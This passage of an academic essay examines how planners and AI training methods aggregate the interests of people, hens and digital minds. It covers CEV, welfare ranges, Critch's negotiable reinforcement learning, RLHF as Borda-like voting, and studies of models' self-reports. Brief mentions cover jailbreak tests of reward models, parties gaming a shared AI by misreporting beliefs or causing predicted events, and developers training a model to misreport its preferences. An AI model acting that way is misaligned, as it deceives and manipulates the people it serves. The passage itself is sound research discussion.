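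The repair also changes whose opinion counts among people. Suppose the hens are in cages and Ann and Ben have 14 units each. Ann would find it just as good to have the hens on pasture and 10 units for herself, and Ben would find it just as good with 13. The hens would gain, so the planner ranks this outcome at least as high as the current one. But it leaves Ann poorer than Ben, and a planner who gives strong priority to the poorer person would rather have pasture with 11 units each, even though Ben loses 2 units and Ann gains only 1. The planner therefore approves of moving the hens when each person must give up 3 units, although Ben would have given up only 1. If the priority for the poorer person is absolute, the argument works for any amount below 4, the most Ann would give up. Ben can't use the same argument in reverse, because putting the hens back in cages would require a unanimous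 preference.

Fleurbaey and Van der Linden call the general result "a form of dictatorship" by the people who care most about other species. But the decisive preference need not belong to any one person. In an appendix, they rank preferences by how speciesist they are, where a less speciesist person would give up more of the private good for a small improvement in animal welfare. They then build a composite preference that follows the least speciesist person at each point. Suppose Ann would give up 4 units of the private good to move hens from cages to a barn and 1 more to give them pasture, while Ben would give up 2 and then 3. The composite uses Ann's 4 for the first step and Ben's 3 for the second, so the whole improvement is worth 7 units under the composite, although neither Ann nor Ben would give up more than 5 for it.

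Hens do well under this rule if even one person cares about them intensely. Ben may reasonably complain that the planner set out to treat people equally but ended up ignoring his view of the hens. If nobody cares much, the rule protects the hens only from a unanimous wish to make their lives worse, and it gives no reason to spend much on improving them. The model also treats the welfare of all other species as one quantity, so somebody must already have decided how to weigh a hen's gain against a wild bird's loss.

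### A computer model as proxy

Baum thought there was perhaps no alternative to a human proxy for beings that nobody can question. A more ambitious approach is to model the party's own mind. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind, improve each model in these ways, and act on the wishes that the improved models share.

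The standard version includes only humans now alive. Its defenders argue that if animals ought to matter, people who reflected long enough would want them to, so the AI would protect animals. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies with two imaginary versions. One models only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other models only men. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everybody and men might care equally about women, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks hens have at least as much reason to object to a version that models only humans. His own version would include the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

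Moret also argues that the animals have more to fear than the women would. People usually care more about those who resemble them, and women resemble men far more than hens resemble people. History supports this too, since people already cause enormous suffering on farms for what Moret considers an almost negligible pleasure in the taste of meat. An AI that served only human wishes might spread wildlife to other planets or run huge numbers of simulated minds. Such victims are easier to produce than human ones because digital minds are simple to copy, wild animals suffer without anyone having to guard them, and it is often unclear whether either is suffering.

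Moret's proposal has to deal with minds that don't exist yet. If the AI served whoever would exist after it acted, it could create a vast number of minds with one easily satisfied wish, satisfy it, and neglect everyone else. Instead, the AI serves those who exist at the time and adds new minds once they come into existence. The models of existing beings would know this rule, so they could foresee that approving a plan to create such minds would mean sharing control with them. This lets present beings decide which minds get to exist and protects their preferences from being outweighed by those of new minds, though not by those of existing ants.

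Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving animals out. One is that their extrapolated wishes might be so unlike human ones that people would hate the result. Moret replies that although predators may want to keep hunting, their prey's wish not to suffer would count heavily against this. Yudkowsky also thinks including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included, since the AI's designers would be siding with animal lovers. But his own version includes small children and people who have never heard of AI, who have no say in the design either. Moret is right that this makes it hard to justify excluding hens merely because the people in charge don't care about them.

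A harder objection to answer is that humans, or an AI that humans designed, would still build the model of the hen. The procedure asks what she would want if she were more the hen she wished she were, but she may have no wishes about what kind of hen to be. Somebody would also have to decide how much knowledge and intelligence to add before the result expressed the wishes of a newly invented creature instead of hers. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either. Unlike hens, though, people could read the conclusions and protest. Women, for example, could tell the designers of the men-only version that men had misunderstood them. Dusel and Wieck raise a similar concern about economic methods that try to take the animal's perspective, since inferring that perspective can bring human bias back in.

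The objection matters more for some wishes than for others. Designers could completely misjudge whether a reflective hen would want chicks, a bigger brain or a share of the electricity, but they would probably be right that she wouldn't want a broken leg. So a crude model would still protect hens against the worst treatment, which is much of what Moret hopes for.

That is less certain for digital minds, and Moret himself describes how including them could backfire. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to recognise their suffering, whereas an indifferent AI might never have created them. Trying to include all sentient beings could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer the human version, and leave animals worse off than before.

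### How much can a hen feel?

Researchers can try to estimate how well a hen's life is going instead of asking what she would want. The research organisation Rethink Priorities uses "capacity for welfare" to mean how good and how bad things can be for an animal. It distinguishes this from moral status, which on graded views such as Kagan's determines how much each unit of welfare counts.

Espinosa and Treich make the same separation in a formula. Leaving out some refinements, an animal adds the following to total welfare:

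moral weight × utility potential × standardised welfare

Standardised welfare runs from 0 to 1 and measures where an animal stands within its own range. Utility potential, a term for the animal's capacity for welfare, converts this into units that are comparable between species. The moral weight is an ethical choice, and equals 1 for someone who thinks equal interests count equally. Suppose better housing moves a hen from 0.2 to 0.6, her potential is 0.3 of a human's, and her moral weight is 1. She gains 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.12 of a human range. Multiplying by 0.3 again because hens are "worth less" would be the double counting that Delon objected to.

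In 2023, Rethink Priorities published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven kinds of farmed animals. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in. The researchers assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and listed about ninety traits that might bear on how strongly an animal can feel them. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each kind of animal, then used several models to estimate welfare ranges from the traits. Finally, they combined the models and adjusted for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. For chickens, the middle estimate was about 0.33 of a human's range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.87. Across that interval, the number of hens needed to match one person ranges from 500 to just over one.

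The interval doesn't cover every doubt, because the estimates depend on a theory of welfare. The economists Fleurbaey and Leppanen, whose criticism Dusel and Wieck report, think that a focus on pleasure and pain is itself partly human-centred. Mental states matter a great deal to humans but may matter less to other species. One alternative is to count other goods as well, such as friendship or freedom. The philosopher Bob Fischer, who led the Rethink Priorities project, has calculated that, for any species, a theory based only on pleasure and pain gives capacities about a third as large as a theory that counts more goods, or a tenth as large on more cautious assumptions. This adjustment cancels out in a comparison between hens and humans if it is the same for both, but if only humans have the extra goods, a hen's 0.33 falls to 0.11 or 0.03.

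### The two-envelopes problem

Even a planner who has settled on a theory and a set of probabilities can't simply take an average, because the result depends on whose capacity is the unit. Suppose a hen's capacity is equally likely to be a hundredth of a human's or equal to it. If the human's capacity is the unit, the hen's expected capacity is (0.01 + 1)/2, or 0.505, so a hen gets about half a human's weight. If the hen's capacity is the unit, the human's is equally likely to be 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, so a hen gets 1/50.5 of a human's weight, or about a fiftieth.

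Suppose that under some plan one person loses a tenth of her range and each hen gains a fifth of its own. If each hen has a weight of 0.505, one hen's gain is enough to justify the plan, but at a weight of 0.02 it takes 26 hens.

The name comes from an older puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain double or half your amount, so it seems to be worth 25% more on average. You would apparently gain by swapping, and then gain again by swapping back.

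In the hens' case, the two calculations differ in what they hold fixed. With human units, people feel the same amount in both scenarios and the doubt is only about hens. With hen units, hens feel the same amount in both and the doubt is about people. Let *r* be a human's capacity in the scenario where hens have a hundredth of it, divided by a human's capacity in the scenario where the two are equal. The ratio of the expected capacities is then

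hen's weight = (0.01*r* + 1)/(*r* + 1)

| What the planner assumes across the two scenarios | *r* | Hen's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Humans feel the same amount in both | 1 | 0.505 |
| Where hens feel less, humans feel more, both by a factor of ten | 10 | 0.1 |
| Hens feel the same amount in both | 100 | 0.02 |

A common answer is to fix the human unit, because people know from experience what pain is like and have to infer everything else. This favours the hens. It is reasonable if the open question is how a hen's pain compares with a familiar human one, but less convincing if the question concerns pain in general, such as whether a larger brain produces more of it. If it does, human pain is greater than people had supposed, and knowing how it feels doesn't settle that. Any party could also make the same argument for its own unit, so a hen able to reason this way would fix hers and conclude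 that a person was worth 50 hens.

Another answer is to average the logarithms of the possible ratios, which gives 0.1 whichever unit one starts from, so neither side gains from the choice of unit. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance that hens feel nothing, even 1%, reduces their weight to zero. One could average only over the cases in which hens feel something and then multiply by the probability of sentience, but this treats a capacity of zero very differently from a capacity of one in a billion.

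Some people think the scenarios differ in values rather than facts, so there is no common quantity of feeling to average. On this view, the scenarios are more like rival moral theories, and the methods for giving theories equal influence apply, including the variance rule. When there are only two options, those methods amount to a vote between the theories, which here is a tie. A planner could also split the budget and spend half as each theory recommends. This gives hens a secure share even if their expected weight is low, and protects people from losing everything because of a small chance that hens feel a great deal.

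None of these answers works in every case, and the best choice depends on what the planner is unsure about. The problem is worse for digital minds because the range of possible capacities is wider. If a digital mind is equally likely to have a thousandth of a human's capacity or a thousand times as much, its expected weight is about 500 times a human's when measured in human units, but about 0.002 times a human's when measured in its own units.

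### What can a digital mind's own reports add?

Digital minds could tell people how they feel, which hens can't do, but a report is useful evidence only if a being is more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an animal feels pain. The observer expects animals of this kind to guard an injured leg in 90% of cases if they feel pain and in 30% if they don't. Seeing the animal guard its injured leg raises the chance to 25%. If a chatbot would say "I am in pain" equally often whether or not it was, hearing it say so would leave a 10% estimate unchanged.

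A hen's behavior gives researchers limited evidence of what she wants, but nobody trained her to produce it. They can watch what she avoids, or how hard she pushes against a weighted door to reach open ground. Today's language models can describe their feelings as often as anyone asks, but training shapes what they say. They learn to write from human texts, which are full of people describing their feelings, so they would probably produce such descriptions even if they felt nothing. Developers then train them further, often including on how to answer questions about their own consciousness. A model may therefore claim to suffer because of the texts it learned from, or deny it because of the later training.

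In 2025, the research organisation Eleos AI interviewed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 about its welfare. The model's statements about its own experience varied readily with how the interviewer framed the conversation, and Eleos did not treat them as strong evidence either way. A hen's preferences also depend somewhat on her circumstances, but whether she likes her cage doesn't depend on what an interviewer suggests.

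Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' reports about themselves against what happens inside them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing. So its reports were sometimes about its internal state and not just imitations of human speech, but it usually failed to detect the injected concept.

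That experiment works because the researcher knows what he put in. Nobody knows how to inject a pain and confirm that it is one, so a model could pass every test of this kind and still be wrong about whether it suffers. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt studied claims of experience directly. In one experiment, a model claimed to have experiences more often when they weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play, and less often when they strengthened them. This counts against the view that the claims are an act and the denials are sincere. It doesn't show that the claims are true, because a model trained on human texts may describe itself as a human would once it stops playing an assistant.

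Baum expected an AI's values to be easier to measure than a human's because its code may be open to inspection. Lindsey's experiment gives this some support, and no similar test exists for hens. But the same access lets a developer change what the system reports, which can alter a decision. In the original three-plan example, the sum rule picks the server plan because the digital mind rates barn at 5, pasture at 4 and server at 10. If its owners trained it to rate every plan at 5, the sums would be 16 for barn, 15 for pasture and 13 for server. People would then get the barn plan because the digital mind had reported no preference.

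## What happens when the parties disagree about the facts?

Even if a planner knows exactly what every party wants, the parties may expect different results from the same plan. If the energy comes from a dam, for instance, people may expect dry years and the digital mind wet ones. Such differences can cause conflict, but they can also lead parties with opposed interests to agree. The Pareto condition then requires the planner to follow their agreement, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the facts.

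### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him. Both want to fight, so the Pareto condition ranks the duel above no duel. But the duel is worthwhile for a man only if his true chance of winning is more than 83%, and this can't hold for both because their chances can't add up to more than 100%. If each man's chance is 50%, the duel is worth −2 to him.

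Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this spurious unanimity: the parties share a preference but not the reasons for it. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, and the others because they expect too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin thinks that because their reasons conflict, their agreement gives an international organisation no case for funding the bridge. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea, just as Gilboa and his co-authors don't claim that their argument rules out the duel.

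The same thing can happen in the running case. Suppose the digital mind gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and people give it 0.3. Someone proposes adopting the server plan if it rains and the barn plan if it stays dry. The digital mind thinks it has a 0.8 chance of getting its favourite plan, and people think they have a 0.7 chance of getting theirs. Both prefer this bet to a coin toss, even though one day's rain doesn't affect how good either plan is.

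Even agreement on a voting rule can be spurious. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds rule, because each side believes more than two thirds of the voters agree with it. So very different parties may all consent to a procedure only because each of them expects to win.

### Why a compromise belief fails

Harsanyi's theorem assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, dropped that assumption and let the parties and the planner each have their own probabilities. If the parties' beliefs and utilities differ enough, weak Pareto forces the planner to adopt one party's probabilities or one party's utilities, which is a form of dictatorship, and strong Pareto leads to a contradiction.

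The rain bet shows why the planner can't simply average the two forecasts. Suppose she does, and gives rain a probability of 0.55. For her, the bet is then as good as a lottery with a 55% chance of the server plan and a 45% chance of the barn plan, whatever weights she gives the parties. But people think the bet gives them a 70% chance of the barn plan, and the digital mind thinks it has an 80% chance of the server plan. Both strictly prefer the bet to the lottery, so the planner violates weak Pareto by being indifferent. The same argument works for any probability between 0.3 and 0.8.

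Letting the planner's beliefs be less precise than a single probability does not easily avoid the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the result to much more general preferences and finds that it is still difficult to keep the Pareto condition without ignoring some individuals. According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up the Pareto condition than let the planner be less rational than the parties. His argument about reasons also supports giving up the condition, without assuming anything about how the planner handles probabilities.

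### A weaker Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues keep part of the Pareto condition. If every party is indifferent between two options, and all parties agree on the probability of every outcome of both, the planner must be indifferent too. This condition applies to a fair coin toss but not to the duel or the rain bet. They prove that the planner satisfies it exactly when her utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

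This result means Harsanyi's sum can still be used when the parties disagree about the facts. It allows a planner to give every party positive weight, but ruling out zero or negative weights requires further conditions. Gilboa and his co-authors think the result matters politically, because a government might feel excused from trying to represent its minorities if combining everyone's views were impossible.

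The weights on the parties' welfare can differ from the weights on their beliefs, so a planner could count hens' welfare fully in the sum and leave hens out of the average of beliefs. Hens would then benefit from what the other parties know about disease or the weather without having to forecast anything.

Averaging can give a badly wrong answer, however, when the parties have different private information. In Mongin's example, 90% of the balls in an urn are black and 10% are white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. A planner who has seen neither draw asks both how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. The number is even only if both balls are white or both are black, so someone who drew a white ball will answer 10% and someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the planner can work out that both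 drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

The weaker Pareto condition has the same problem. Suppose one of three horses will win a race. Ann has learned that horse 1 will lose and Ben that horse 2 will lose, and each thinks the remaining two equally likely to win. To both of them, a bet on horse 3 and a bet that either horse 1 or horse 2 will win each have a 50% chance of paying out. The condition therefore requires the planner to be indifferent between the bets, although together Ann and Ben know that horse 3 will win. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this kind of case and notes that a geometric average, which multiplies the parties' probabilities instead of adding them, puts all the probability on horse 3. But a geometric average also favours dogmatists, because an outcome that any one party considers impossible gets a probability of zero, however good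 the other parties' evidence for it.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knows enough about the parties' beliefs to apply the weaker condition already knows enough to pool this kind of private information. So she has little excuse for ignoring that information. If the parties still disagree after pooling all their information, she needs another basis for choosing between their beliefs.

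*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) instead proposes accepting a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for every party. This allows trade based on different tastes, which can't be mistaken. It rules out the duel and the choice of the rain bet over a coin toss, because no single belief would make both sides want either one.

### A machine that settles bets

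Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach and lets each party judge a deal by its own beliefs. He considers two parties who might share a machine that acts for both, such as two nations with a powerful AI system or a couple with a domestic robot. They want its instructions to be Pareto optimal, so that neither party could expect more without the other expecting less, each judging by its own probabilities.

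In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An equal split would give each only 20. A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights will instead split the cake or favour the same person whatever the colour, depending on the weights, so at least one of them expects less than 27.

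Critch proves that to be Pareto optimal, the machine must use each party's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action serves that party, and must also change the parties' weights as it makes observations:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what the machine has observed

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the new weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The proof treats the two parties' outlooks as two theories about a single world. Under each theory, one party's beliefs are true and its utility is what matters. A Pareto optimal machine acts like someone who is unsure which theory is right and follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Each observation that one party predicted better raises the weight of that party's theory, and therefore of its utility function. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change,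 and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

The rain forecasts give these weights:

| Party | Starting weight | Probability of rain | Weight after rain | Weight after a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40/0.55 = 73% | 0.10/0.45 = 22% |
| People | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15/0.55 = 27% | 0.35/0.45 = 78% |

In the original three-plan example, people lose 4 and the digital mind gains 5 if the server plan replaces the barn plan. Leaving the hens out for now, the machine picks the server plan if the digital mind's weight is above 4/9, or about 44%. It therefore picks the server plan after rain and the barn plan after a dry day, which is the bet both parties wanted.

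### Better forecasters, and parties that can't forecast

The rule favours whoever predicts better, even when the prediction has nothing to do with what the parties need. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where the answer affects the parties' plans only because they have bet on it.

The winner may still be a poor forecaster. Suppose it rains on 15 of the next 30 days and both parties repeat the same forecasts every day. Both are badly wrong, but the people's 0.3 is slightly closer to the actual rate of 0.5 than the digital mind's 0.8, so people hold 98% of the weight by the end of the month. A party that revises its forecasts as it learns does better, because it loses weight only for the mistakes it makes along the way.

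Certainty is more dangerous for a party. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake on a grid. The first party wanted the agent to reach one goal and was certain that its moves would always succeed. The second wanted it to reach another goal and thought that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal and turned towards the first party's goal only after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. Because the first party had ruled out failure, its weight fell to zero at once, and no later success could have restored it.

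Parties that can gather information have an advantage before the betting starts. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If people knew that the digital mind was reading thousands of weather stations, they would probably adopt its forecast, and there would be nothing to bet on. If they didn't know, they would accept bets they were likely to lose. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in return for another's information, so a well-informed party can gain by trading its information or by betting on it. He also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs. A party that can influence events could make its own predictions come true, for instance by forecasting a power cut and then causing it.

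Hens can't state a forecast, so somebody has to supply one for them. Suppose the hens and the digital mind start with equal weights, and the hens' guardian cautiously gives rain a 50% chance every day. The digital mind gives 80% to the weather it expects and is right on 24 days out of 30. After a month, the hens have 0.3% of the weight. They have lost almost all their influence over their own living conditions because they couldn't predict the weather, although nothing about their welfare has changed.

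A guardian could prevent this by always forecasting the weighted average of the other parties' forecasts. If people, the hens and the digital mind each start with a third of the weight, the guardian gives rain a probability of 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. After rain, the hens' new weight is 0.55/(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.55), which is still one third. Copying the average every day keeps their weight constant while the other two bet against each other. This works only if the guardian sees the other forecasts first and the other parties allow the copying.

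### Did the losers agree to it?

The obvious defence of shifting weights is that each party accepted the bet and expected to gain from it. If people think the digital mind is wrong about the rain, refusing to let them bet on it overrides their judgement about their own interests. Critch and Russell add that nations that can't agree on how to share an AI system may race to build rival ones, leaving less time to make any of them safe, so a deal that looks better to both sides could prevent a disaster.

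But the agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, since Alice and Bob prefer the bet only because each expects the other to lose. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet gives them a total of 30, while an equal split gives them 40. The defence seems adequate when two companies stake some of their profits, but it is much weaker when a party stakes all its future influence. Most societies already refuse to enforce contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. The defence also doesn't apply to hens, who never accepted anything, and a guardian's consent can't make up for that if the guardian had no reason to gamble.

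Consent at the start may not last either. In the frozen-lake experiment, Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing party would expect from the agent at each step, and found that its expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal. They note that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Whether it can depends on its bargaining power. Bargaining power also affects the starting weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them, and even giving one party all the weight from the beginning is Pareto optimal.

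Pooling beliefs first would remove the bets. The parties would share their evidence, settle on one set of probabilities and then use fixed weights. This helps poor forecasters and hens, who benefit from better information without losing influence. But the parties must reveal what they know, which gives the well informed a reason to withhold it until they get something in return. Somebody must also choose the pooling method, and a party that can manufacture confident reports could shift the average in its favor. The parties may still disagree after sharing everything, because not every difference in belief comes from a difference in information.

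Fixing the weights while letting each party keep its own beliefs protects everyone from ruin and requires no agreement about the facts. However, Alice and Bob would then each expect 20 from an equal split instead of 27 from the bet, and parties confident in their forecasts may prefer to build their own machines. One compromise is to let the weights shift but never fall below a floor. The floor would limit what confident parties could win from each other, but it would give the losers a reason to stay in the agreement. For hens, the floor would have to equal their starting weight, since they have no forecasts to bet on.

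## Whom do the methods that train AI systems on human feedback favour?

Companies that build AI chatbots combine the preferences of many people, though they rarely describe this as voting. Their main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies that use RLHF. The people who compare answers often disagree, and training acts as an aggregation rule because it turns their conflicting judgements into a single standard for a good answer.

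### How many judgements become one score

A model that can already write produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After many raters have judged many pairs, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score *r*. They fit the scores so that this formula matches the raters' choices as closely as possible:

chance that A beats B = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

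In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers while limiting how far it can move from its original version.

This works well for a single rater who makes occasional mistakes. She errs more often when two answers are close in quality, so how often she errs indicates how large the difference is. But when raters have different preferences, their choices don't come from a single set of utilities. The scores then describe what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical" user.

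Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if every pair of answers comes up equally often, the scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, which gives an answer a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. A result by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* helps explain why. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates. This is also the Borda order, because an answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

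A rater therefore affects an answer's score through where she ranks it. How much she gains from the answer matters only if it changes that ranking or how reliably she reports it.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain 3 from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Its score is then higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the chatbot towards A. But the average gain is 0.6 from A and 1.2 from B, so the sum rule would choose B. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because the raters would have made the same choices if A's supporters had gained 3 and B's supporters 1.

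Raters' mistakes can help the minority. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gains in place of the scores, A's supporters pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters pick B 95% of the time. A then wins 46% of the comparisons, so B gets the higher score. With these gains, A wins only if its supporters pick it more than about 83% of the time. Raters with little at stake therefore have more influence if they choose carefully.

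The result also depends on which other answers the raters see. We can add an answer C to the example in which raters never make mistakes. A's supporters rank C last, and B's supporters rank it between B and A. A still beats B by 60% to 40%, and it beats C by the same margin. But B beats C every time, so B's average win rate is 70%, against 60% for A. The minority now gets its favourite because the list includes an answer that everybody ranks below B.

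Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which saves wealthy pupils a little time but could keep poorer pupils from going to college. The scores would rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average followed the same pattern for every answer, but here poorer pupils care far more about the grants than wealthy pupils do.

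Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and raters who could report how strong their preferences are would have a reason to exaggerate.

Another approach is to record the disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so in 4%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged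 the answer by a point near the bottom of its range. This cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score resembles the minimum rule. It favours any group that strongly objects to an answer. This would help the poorer pupils if the model could detect how much they lose, but it would equally help a small group that objected to an answer everyone else needed.

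### When raters misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that the Borda count can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. Averages have the same weakness. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average drops to 4, which is closer to her true rating. The median would be 6 either way.

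Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked what this kind of misreporting does to a minority. They analysed a system for deciding what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone, which Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). The system uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people made about 18 million choices between two groups of potential victims. The system represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, then averages the lists.

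Feffer and his co-authors built a mathematical model of this method with two groups, each made up of people who agree with one another. Each group's weights form an arrow of fixed length. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more pairs of outcomes the groups disagree about. The average arrow points between the two. The table shows how often the minority gets its way in disputed cases when everyone is honest.

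| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Minority of 20% prevails in | Minority of 40% prevails in |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 19.6% of disputes | 39.8% of disputes |
| 50% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 83% | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The minority always gets less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, and the remainder points largely in the majority's direction.

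If both groups report strategically, the minority can lose every dispute. Suppose it makes up 40% of the population and the two honest arrows are at right angles. The majority can tilt its reported arrow about 42 degrees away from the minority's, so that the average points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority can't improve its result by changing its own report, because it can't make its arrow any longer. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle on a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. With a 40% minority, no stable pair of reports exists when the groups disagree about more than roughly 77% of pairs of options.

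Taking the median of each weight removes individuals' incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of one randomly drawn person gives each group exactly its share on average and also rewards honesty. Critics consider such lotteries too dependent on chance for major decisions.

The strategic result requires people to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average points. Paid raters who compare a few dozen chatbot answers probably don't know this and have little reason to care. The organisers of a campaign might know and care, particularly if they knew their ratings would shape a widely used model. The result for honest reports is more worrying because it doesn't depend on strategy.

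### Choosing the rule on purpose

In their 2024 agenda, Conitzer and colleagues observe that developers use such rules without choosing them. They want developers to decide explicitly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. To show that the choice of rule can change the outcome, they give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count and two other established voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

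They propose having a small jury rank the same set of answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before fitting any scores. They also propose training a model to predict how a rater with given characteristics would judge an answer, then using it to simulate a representative population. This could correct for a pool of raters that contains too many wealthy families, although it wouldn't by itself make a small group's high stakes count for more. It would also give influence to whoever decides which characteristics matter. For contested questions, they suggest the chatbot could present several typical answers instead of one winner.

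At the time, researchers and companies mostly recruited raters through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or data-labelling firms such as Scale AI. Whose views counted therefore depended partly on who did this kind of work. Conitzer and his co-authors suggest choosing raters with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

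Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, doubt that better voting is enough. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations that bear on a decision, from social aggregation, which combines people's judgements about it. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a social media site. Moral aggregation weighs the privacy of a naked child against the value of a historical record of war. Social aggregation combines people's judgements about whether the photograph should stay.

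Developers turn to social aggregation when they can't agree on how to weigh the considerations. Baum and Slavkovik reply that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because somebody still has to make Seth Baum's three decisions, on standing, measurement and aggregation. Their view is close to that of Conitzer and colleagues, who also ask in their 2024 agenda who the raters should be, though Baum and Slavkovik present it as a disagreement. They do add the argument that some decisions shouldn't go to a collective vote at all. For example, someone who wants her own phone to block nude images shouldn't need other users' agreement.

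### How much welfare do comparisons lose?

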